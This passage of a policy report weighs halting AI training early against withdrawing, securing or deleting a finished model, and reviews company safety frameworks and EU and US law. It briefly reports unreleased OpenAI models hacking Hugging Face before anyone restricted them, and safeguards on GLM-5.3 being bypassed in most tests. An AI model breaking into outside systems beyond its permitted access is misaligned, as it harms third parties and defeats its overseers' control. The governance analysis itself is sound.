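The table assumes that an unnecessary halt costs $1 billion if one developer stops and $10 billion if the whole industry does. Both figures are invented. The last two rows assume an outbreak ten times as costly as the forecasters' minimum.

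| Who stops | Cost of a false alarm | Damage from an outbreak | Expected loss from a missed danger | Halt early if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $1 billion | $1 trillion | $4 billion | 20% |
| Whole industry | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $4 billion | 71% |
| One developer | $1 billion | $10 trillion | $40 billion | 2% |
| Whole industry | $10 billion | $10 trillion | $40 billion | 20% |

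Halting training early is better when it has few downsides or when the possible outbreak is very bad. The size of the worst outbreak matters most and is the hardest to estimate, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to stop given the same test result.

The table rests on two assumptions that favor early halts. The first is that nothing else would reduce the danger during the year, although a developer could add filters or withdraw the model. The second, in the rows for one developer, is that nobody else has an equally dangerous model. If a rival does, stopping one company prevents much less than $4 billion in expected losses.

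The chance that a model that trips a test is dangerous depends on how well the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose one leading model in ten is dangerous, and 95% of dangerous models trip a test, but so do 90% of harmless ones. Tripping the test then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.5%. A test that nearly every leading model trips provides roughly this little evidence. If a harder test were still tripped by 95% of dangerous models but by only 20% of harmless ones, tripping it would raise the chance to about 35%. If the cut-off for halting training were a 20% chance of danger, only the harder test would justify a halt.

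Adding safeguards requires less evidence than halting training because safeguards cost less. If better filters cost $100 million and would prevent half of a $4 billion loss, they are worth adding once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 5%. With numbers like these, Anthropic was right to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on evidence that would not have justified stopping its training. METR also recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since the latest classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

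A halt rule would work better with a quick test that predicted laboratory success. The transcripts of the Active Site trial show where bad advice misled beginners, and testers can test a new model on the same problems in days. If later trials showed that beginners succeed once models stop making those mistakes, a regulator could use such a test to halt training mid-run, with much less risk of stopping a harmless model.

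## How much of an earlier halt the later measures can replace

People who would halt training early and people who would wait for a trial disagree first about how much protection a developer gives up by waiting. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a successful system of rules would most likely have to prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing one afterwards is much harder. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, which fill large data centres that a government can find, while running the finished model takes only a few.

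This difference matters once a copy leaves the developer's control. Until then, it matters little how many other people own enough chips to run the model. The value of the later measures therefore depends on how the harm would happen.

### Five routes to harm

A dangerous model can lead to harm in five ways. Members of the public may use it before the trial result arrives or afterwards. Someone may steal the weights, an insider may misuse the model, or another developer may build one with the same ability. The table shows what each measure would do on its own. In the last column, the developer stops training before the model becomes dangerous.

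| Route | Withdrawal | Stronger weight security | Restricted internal use | Deletion | Earlier halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public use before the result | Too late | Too late | Too late | Too late | Prevents it |
| Public use afterwards | Ends it, apart from saved answers | No effect | No effect | Ends it, apart from saved answers | Prevents it |
| Theft | Leaves fewer copies to guard | Lowers the risk from then on | Leaves fewer people who can copy the weights | Ends the risk, if no copy survives anywhere | Prevents it, unless a saved checkpoint is nearly as capable |
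| Insiders | No effect | Makes copying harder | Limits what staff can ask and do | Ends the risk, if no copy survives anywhere | Prevents it, with the same exception |
| Another developer | Ends copying through the model's answers | Protects some of the methods | No effect | Ends copying through the model's answers | Little effect, unless others halt too |

No later measure can change what the public did with the model before the trial result. This problem does not arise if the developer never released the model. For a released model, good filters make the period before the result less dangerous, but only if they run from the first day.

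The later measures work best against public use after the result, as long as the developer has kept the weights private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model over three million times a month.

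The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but leading models have only recently become worth stealing for this purpose, and victims often miss a skilled break-in.

A stolen model may also be less useful if it is expensive to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing their spending on training and instead let models do 100 times as much computing for each answer. A thief who wanted to run such a model as widely as its developer did would pay far more to run it than the developer had paid to train it. This would discourage a commercial rival, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a weapons programme, which needs the model for only one project.

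*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests building models that run only on particular hardware, so that someone who stole the weights could not easily use them without that hardware. A developer would probably have to plan for this before training, so it is of little use if the model is already finished when the trial results arrive.

Insiders have had access since before the model was finished, and restricting them after the result does not undo what they have already asked or copied, or what the model has done by itself during internal use. The OpenAI systems that O'Brien reported on had hacked another company before anyone could restrict them.

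### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model serves 300 million people for eight months before a trial shows that it crosses the halt threshold. At the earlier illustrative rate, 30 of them are would-be attackers. The developer then withdraws the model and secures the weights, which still have a 5% chance of being stolen each year. The chance that they are stolen within the next three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

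We can compare theft with public use by counting attacker-months, where one attacker-month is one would-be attacker having the model for one month. Eight months of public use by 30 attackers gives 30 × 8 = 240 attacker-months. If the 5% yearly chance of theft also applied during those eight months, a thief who kept the model private would add only about four attacker-months on average over the whole 44 months, because a theft would probably never happen. If the thief published the weights and all 30 attackers could run them, the average addition would be about 110.

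| What the developer does | Months of public use | Chance of theft in the three years after the result | Attacker-months if a thief keeps the model private | Attacker-months if a thief publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model, then locks it away | 8 | 14% | 244 | 350 |
| Releases it, then deletes it one month after the result | 8 | 0.4% | 241 | 280 |
| Never releases it, but keeps it | 0 | 14% | 4 | 120 |
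| Stops training at a checkpoint that is nearly as capable, and keeps that | 0 | 14% | 4 | 120 |
| Stops training while the model is still harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer had left the model on sale for all 44 months, the public would have had 1,320 attacker-months of access. Withdrawing the model and locking it away prevents about four-fifths of that, and most of the rest comes from the eight months before the result. The share prevented falls to little more than half if the developer would have replaced the model after 18 months anyway, because the public has already had it for eight of those months.

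Deletion after one month almost eliminates the chance of later theft, but it doesn't reduce the 3.4% chance that someone stole the weights during the first eight months. That figure is probably too low for a model on sale, because there are copies in many data centres. If the annual chance of theft were 10%, the figure would be 6.8%.

Stopping training at a late checkpoint has the same result as finishing the model and never releasing it, since either way the developer has a dangerous file to guard. A developer gets the full benefit of an earlier halt only by stopping well before the model becomes dangerous or by also deleting the last checkpoints.

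These totals treat all attackers as equally dangerous, which makes the later measures look better. Suppose a state that stole the model would be 100 times as dangerous as a member of the public using it. The four attacker-months from theft would then count as about 400, more than all the public use before the result. Deleting the model after a month would reduce the 400 to about 150. A developer worried mainly about beginners should therefore focus on the months before the result, and one worried about states on how long it keeps the weights and how well it guards them.

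### How soon other developers catch up

The example assumes that nobody else has an equally dangerous model. That may not stay true for long, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close behind the leading companies' models.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a model available only through its developer first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure is more relevant here because it measures how long Anthropic was ahead of open-weight models at that level.

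Other estimates are longer. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the older leading model was not significantly better. When it required a strictly higher score, the average rose to six months. It also warned that the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also estimates a longer lag on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six).

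The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and estimated the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from its earlier measurement of six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag | Lead remaining eight months after release |
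|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, November 2026 | 64 days | None |
| Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | None |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | None |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | None |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests of various abilities | 8 to 10 months | Up to 2 months |

If an open-weight model catches up *L* months after release and the trial result arrives *D* months after release, withdrawing the original model gains at most *L* − *D* months, or nothing if *L* is less than *D*. An earlier halt by the same developer gains at most *L* months. With a four-month lag, an earlier halt in the example would prevent 120 of the 1,320 attacker-months, and a withdrawal after eight months would prevent none. With a ten-month lag, the earlier halt would prevent 300 and the withdrawal 60. The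 earlier halt prevents more in both cases, but most of the attacker-months remain if only one developer halts.

The real lead could be longer for two reasons. Some open-weight developers distill leading models, so a leader that stopped early would also slow them down. Nobody has measured how far open-weight models lag in helping beginners with laboratory work, and that lag could be longer than the lag in general ability if developers filter their training data.

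Open-weight models are also less cautious about biology. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biology questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. An attacker who loses access to a well-filtered model may therefore find an open-weight replacement easier to use, even if it is slightly less capable.

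Such a replacement can arrive while a government is still deciding what to do. GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks. Opus 4.8 was the weaker model to which Anthropic had been diverting risky requests. But CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

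A short lead can still be valuable if defenders use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete cyberattacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but its account of the timing agrees fairly well with Barry's estimate.

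Anthropic got those five months because it recognised the danger before a general release. If it had learned of the danger from a trial eight months later, attackers could have used the model from the start and defenders would have had no lead. Defenders against biological weapons would also gain less from five months.

Other leading companies may need no time to catch up. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed since it began testing. If the developer of either model had halted alone, the other developer would still have had a model with a similar jump in ability.

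Running a model with the dangerous ability also takes less powerful hardware over time. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year. By then, a government trying to contain the ability would have to consider home computers as well as data centres.

A halt covering every developer would remove the limit set by the lag only if it began before someone published an equally capable model. If the lag is four months and the trial takes eight, an industry-wide halt triggered by the result would begin about four months too late. It would stop developers from building more dangerous models, but it could not recall the one that anyone could already download.

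### What a late result can still stop

A halt order that covered only the tested model would stop no training, because that model is already finished. A late result can still prevent the training of equally or more dangerous models, so a halt rule has to cover them explicitly.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause of this kind. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company would not train another model with "comparable or greater capabilities". It would track a new model's capabilities during training and pause if they caught up with the older model's. Anthropic defined catching up as reaching the same effective compute.

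The pause would end as soon as the security was ready, even if the safeguards against customer misuse were not. That makes sense for a clause about theft, but a rule triggered by an uplift trial would need a different condition for resuming. A regulator might require evidence that the new model's filters work against people like those in the trial, or a better result from a trial of the new model.

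Even this kind of rule can take effect too late. Suppose a successor will use four times the effective compute of the tested model, spread evenly over four months of training. It would match that model's effective compute after about one month. If the trial result arrived in the third month, the developer would already have checkpoints of the successor that were probably more capable than the tested model. An unfinished model may perform worse than its effective compute suggests, which would give the developer some extra time. But four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, so several successors could surpass the tested model before a result appeared.

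A rule should therefore require developers to stop work on a successor before it matches the tested model's abilities. The rule should also cover further training of the tested model and any models built from its weights or trained on its answers. It should apply to other companies too, since a trial of one company's model is evidence about rival models with similar abilities.

Effective compute is a convenient way to draw the line, but it does not always match how dangerous a model is. A larger model might be safer than the tested one if its developer left hazardous biology out of the training data, and a small model specialised in biology might be more dangerous. The rule could add a proxy evaluation, so that a high score halts training even below the line and a developer with good evidence of safety can continue above it. This would reduce false alarms but not eliminate them.

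Barnett would also restrain weaker models that can speed up AI research, because they might help build dangerous successors. The concern is reasonable, but a biology trial provides no evidence about it, so a rule covering such models would need a separate test.

A halt on successors also becomes less effective with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a dangerous successor takes 10,000 chips to train today, a developer could train it in the same time three years from now with about 370 chips at the low rate, or fewer than one at the high rate. Barnett concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to make a halt last more than a few months. This applies to an early halt as much as to a late one, although an early halt starts from a less dangerous level.

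### When the later measures come close

The later measures come close to an earlier halt if the developer had strong security before training ended and either never released the model or released it with filters that worked. In the example, a model that the public never used posed only the risk of theft. That risk is small if the thief would keep the weights private and the main concern is what beginners could do with the model. The developer can then leave the model offline while a second trial checks the first. The developer must also stop any successor that would be as dangerous.

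A developer could arrange this by withholding every new model until its trial was complete. It would then go eight months or more without sales of that model, while competitors could release equally capable ones. Requiring all leading developers to do the same would remove that disadvantage among them, but the requirement would have to cover those that publish weights.

The later measures cannot replace an earlier halt for a model whose weights are public, or for one that people have used for months with weak filters. Deletion cannot undo a theft that has already happened, so the later measures are also a poor substitute when a single theft by a state would be disastrous, unless the model already had security that could stop a state.

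If another developer reaches the same ability before the trial result arrives, the first developer's later measures achieve very little, and an earlier halt by that developer alone would have gained only a few months. Getting the result before others catch up is the hardest condition to meet at present, since most estimates of the lag are shorter than the eight months the Active Site trial took to report. Faster trials would therefore help more than stronger safeguards. If a developer with a four-month lead got the result two months after release, it would have two months left to withdraw the model, warn other developers and ask them not to publish an equivalent.

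## Whether developers and governments would carry the measures out

People who want an earlier halt also doubt that anyone would give up a finished model. A promise to do so is easier to make before training, when the developer may never have to keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $10 billion in sales, and that the developer sees a 5% chance of the model crossing the halt threshold. The expected cost of the promise is then $500 million when the developer makes it. If a trial later shows that the model has crossed the threshold, keeping the promise costs the full $10 billion.

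By then the developer has already had much of the benefit of making the promise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. A company that drops a promise after hiring such people loses some trust, but it probably keeps most of them.

Governments also find it harder to order a model's withdrawal as more hospitals, companies and public agencies come to depend on it.

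### Anthropic's promises up to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's promises were unusually specific, so what happened to them is some of the best evidence about how long such promises last.

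In the May 2025 version, withdrawing a model was the last resort against misuse, and deleting it was the last resort against theft. A model with weak filters but well-guarded weights would therefore have been taken offline but not deleted.

Anthropic also promised to prepare for these decisions by rehearsing a pause in training, a security incident involving the model weights, and a severe jailbreak that forced it to restrict access. It would also warn people inside the company that training might have to stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could approve temporary measures, but had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board.

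Williams and Freund trace an exception to the promises through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act.

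Few people seem to have read Anthropic's policy as conditional. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that it had made a binding commitment to pause, and failed to correct that impression. By February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy, no published test result had forced it to withdraw or delete a model.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer committed the company to pausing when it could not keep risks acceptably low. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers might take the lead, and the one that paused might lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

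Anthropic also blamed unclear evidence. Quick biology tests no longer settled whether its models were dangerous. A large laboratory trial it had supported still gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a study finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case for asking them to do so.

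Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitment was binding. But he thinks the commitment was a mistake, and that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

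Karnofsky's most troubling argument is about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgement. Everyone knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could be extremely damaging, because the policy would then require a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it.

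A developer that judged its own results would face the same pressure under any halt threshold. Removing the consequences of crossing the threshold, as Anthropic did, makes it easier to assess the results honestly, but the assessment then matters less. A regulator could keep the consequences and have someone other than the developer run and interpret the trial.

Karnofsky also wanted goals that staff could reach. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that resist jailbreaks, which was difficult but possible. But the higher security standards required protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to do that within about two years without pausing development or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect was similar. With a goal like that, he says, the company could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make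 small improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

These arguments are stronger against pausing training than against giving up a finished model. A developer that withdraws one model loses sales, and so some money for chips and research, but its staff can keep working on safety and on other models. Deleting weights it cannot protect weakens its competitive position even less if it still has the data and methods. So the fear of falling behind better explains why Anthropic dropped the pause than why it dropped withdrawal and deletion.

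A late trial result would also weaken Karnofsky's case. He expects a unilateral pause to look like a false alarm as long as nobody can show convincingly that the danger is high. A large trial whose result crossed an agreed threshold would come much closer to showing that. He thinks a pause to sound the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he objects to promising one in advance.

### The case against the change

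In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects most to the lack of any test that a model must pass before release. Anthropic now requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and it judges for itself whether its argument is strong. He writes that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself that it has such an argument. He thinks the old safety levels were meant to make Anthropic keep a difficult promise or admit to breaking it.

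The new policy also dropped the old commitments on readiness, and Mowshowitz fears that a company that does not maintain the ability to pause will not seriously consider pausing. The same concern applies to finished models, because a developer can't arrange the contracts and backup systems needed for a withdrawal on the day trial results arrive.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They had worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because publishing a worrying report would attract less scrutiny than breaking a public promise. But they had already doubted that the company would pause. They prefer an open change to a promise that Anthropic would have broken, or escaped by arguing that its models added little to the danger from other developers' models.

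Williams and Freund's preference would be reasonable if those had been the only choices, but Anthropic could have kept some of the less demanding commitments. They suggest this when they propose requiring board approval before the release of especially capable models. Anthropic could also have dropped the pause and kept its promise to delete weights it could not protect. By replacing everything at once, it gave up promises about finished models that were much easier to keep than the pause.

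### What the current policy requires

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a page updated on December 2.

| Situation | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale lacks adequate filters | Quick fixes, then withdrawal | Maintain at least ASL-3 protections, with no set point for withdrawal |
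| The company cannot protect the weights | Isolated network, then deletion | No rule on deletion |
| A new model in training is as capable as one that needs better security | Pause until the security is ready | Delay only models that could automate AI research, and only in certain competitive situations |
| The company goes ahead despite a high risk | Not allowed, apart from the exception for rivals | Publish the reasons, with approval from the board and the Trust if rivals' risks are a major part of the argument |

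Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model in two situations. If the company is in the lead and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it would wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that their own risk is under control, Anthropic would wait until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

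Mowshowitz points out that these rules do not cover the most likely case, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards. Anthropic has not committed to delaying in that case, although it said in April that it might pause even when its rules did not require it to.

"Highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so a biology result would not trigger either rule. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering on November 10 that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so the rules on delay may already apply.

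A bad trial result would change little under this policy, because Anthropic already applies ASL-3 protections to models that might help beginners make weapons. The company would have to discuss the result in one of the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic has promised to use these reports to acknowledge any significant risk a model poses, even if rivals' models pose the same risk, and to explain why the benefits justify it.

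### Two delays in 2026

Developers slowed down twice in the second half of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI had concluded this only the night before. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said eleven days later that it was tightening security and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results. By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

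Anthropic's delay came on November 30, less than two weeks after its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). It may extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

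Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence that investors will not always punish caution, although many things can affect share prices on a single day.

These delays show that Karnofsky was too pessimistic if he meant that no company would slow down alone. They fit his prediction better if six weeks is not a significant delay. Amodei called Anthropic's decision proactive, so it was not a response to a failed test. Both companies also delayed something that did not exist yet, which is much cheaper than withdrawing a model that customers are paying for. GPT-6 Astra itself was not held back for long. AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) describes an engineer using it that autumn.

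Amodei has also proposed a law that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. The Active Site trial took eight months to report, so even after a 90-day wait, a developer could start using the model to build its successor long before such a result arrived.

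More changes may come soon. In October, Anthropic said it planned to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model at the "High" danger level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, so this rule also covers models that only its own staff use.

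A late result could move a model that is already on sale into OpenAI's High category. To follow its own rule, OpenAI would then have to add safeguards or stop offering the model. But the company can change the rule, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that it reserved the right to do so if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. This resembles Anthropic's old exception.

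In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company may have good reasons to update rules that mostly date from 2023, and the new rules may be stricter. But rules that a company rewrites when its models reach a threshold are a poor substitute for an automatic halt.

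Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, the latest in April 2026. Before general release, a model with a critical capability needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body has to approve the safety case, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. This requirement would stop a finished model if the evidence arrived before release, but if trial results arrived eight months later, the company would need to reopen an approval it had already given.

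The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest version's higher security standard but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, had a stricter rule for models that reached its critical risk level. If Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop developing the model, limit access to a small number of experts and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. That amounts to withholding the model, restricting its internal use and securing the weights. The phrase "commercially practical" gave Meta considerable freedom to decide how much protection to provide.

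### Powers under the EU's AI Act

A government can remove one of the main reasons for breaking these promises by requiring the same thing of every developer. The European Union's AI Act already covers finished models. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's enforcement powers over such models took effect on August 2, 2026.

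The EU AI Act is fairly well suited to evidence that arrives after a model is finished. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission can then evaluate the model itself. Both steps can happen before or after release, so a trial result could start the process at any time. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and the Commission may accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal.

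Enforcement is weaker than the word "recall" suggests. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, less than the $10 billion that withdrawal cost in the earlier example. However, the provider would have to withdraw the model only from the EU market, so compliance would also cost less than $10 billion, and an attacker elsewhere could still use the model.

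The Act is less clear about a model that its developer never releases. It mainly regulates models on the EU market and exempts research and development before a model reaches that market. Under one of its introductory recitals, models used purely for internal processes can be exempt from the obligations, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. An American company that kept a dangerous model entirely in-house would have a strong argument that the Act did not apply.

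The Act does not list deletion among the measures the Commission can request. It defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and a developer could do any of these and still keep the weights. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act agree to protect a model's weights until they either publish or securely delete them, but the code leaves that choice to the company.

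### Powers and proposals in the United States

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to take finished models offline. The order came within days of a model's release, although Anthropic had complained in February that government action on AI safety was moving slowly. Officials lifted the order within three weeks, so the episode is stronger evidence that a government will order a withdrawal than that it will maintain one.

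Some state laws make companies' own promises partly enforceable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Developers must also report regularly on the risks from models they use internally. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change, and a $1 million fine is negligible compared with the cost of withdrawing a leading model.

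Such a law can also discourage ambitious promises. Mowshowitz wondered whether Anthropic now describes many of its plans as goals because it wants to avoid violating state laws. The company says it meets its legal obligations through a separate compliance framework, so those laws may not be the reason.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress for federal regulation. None had become law by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

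Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could then refuse to release a finished model if the trial results arrived before approval. If they arrived later, it would have to rely on its power to block a model it had already approved. The approval requirement alone would also not cover a model that a developer uses only internally.

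Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but no trial result would automatically violate a federal standard. A halt threshold is largely meant to settle in advance whether the evidence is strong enough to act on, but officials would still have to decide that it was while the developer and its customers argued that it was not.

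The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would provide the most oversight inside the companies. It would place government evaluators in them, making it harder for a company to conceal a dangerous model that outsiders could not use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, including in a successor to the tested model. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, by which time developers would probably have released several more generations of models.

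The draft would also make developers liable for actions their models take against third parties that were unintended by the developers. This covers a model that hacks another company more clearly than one that helps someone make a weapon. Existing negligence law might cover the second case, and a published trial result would make it hard for a developer to claim it did not know about the danger. Amodei wants any federal law to leave this liability in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because companies' incentives do not match the public interest. An outbreak could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for, so even a company that expected to lose in court would have too little reason to withdraw the model.

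A developer could obey an order blocking a model and still keep its weights, as it could under the EU's law, and a later administration could lift the block. To make deletion enforceable, Congress would have to authorise it explicitly and say which checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and successors it covered. An American regulator secured the deletion of a model in the Everalbum settlement, but the company had agreed to the terms. A developer whose model was worth billions would be much more likely to fight a deletion order in court, and the weights would still exist during the case.

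## What other states could verify

A national law can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model, but it does little to reassure other countries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state could put itself at a strategic disadvantage by showing restraint alone. A government may therefore refuse to limit its own AI unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

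People who want an earlier halt also argue that outsiders can tell whether a country has stopped training large models, but not what it has done with a finished one. They are right that outsiders can't tell whether a model has been deleted, but outsiders are much better able to tell whether it has been withdrawn.

### Checking that large training runs have stopped

The chips that train a leading model are hard to hide, partly because they use so much power. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts even without cooling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty to halt such training in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of these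 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Training at small sites is less of a worry because it is slow. The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than it took to train some models near the state of the art in mid-2025. A site with 10,000 chips could reach that limit in just over a day. A site with 100 would need about four months, and one with 16 would need two years, so inspectors and informants would have time to notice.

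*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect unauthorised training or unauthorised data centres. A state can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Three more are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on chips that report their location or any forbidden use. No single method is foolproof, so Wasil and colleagues would combine several.

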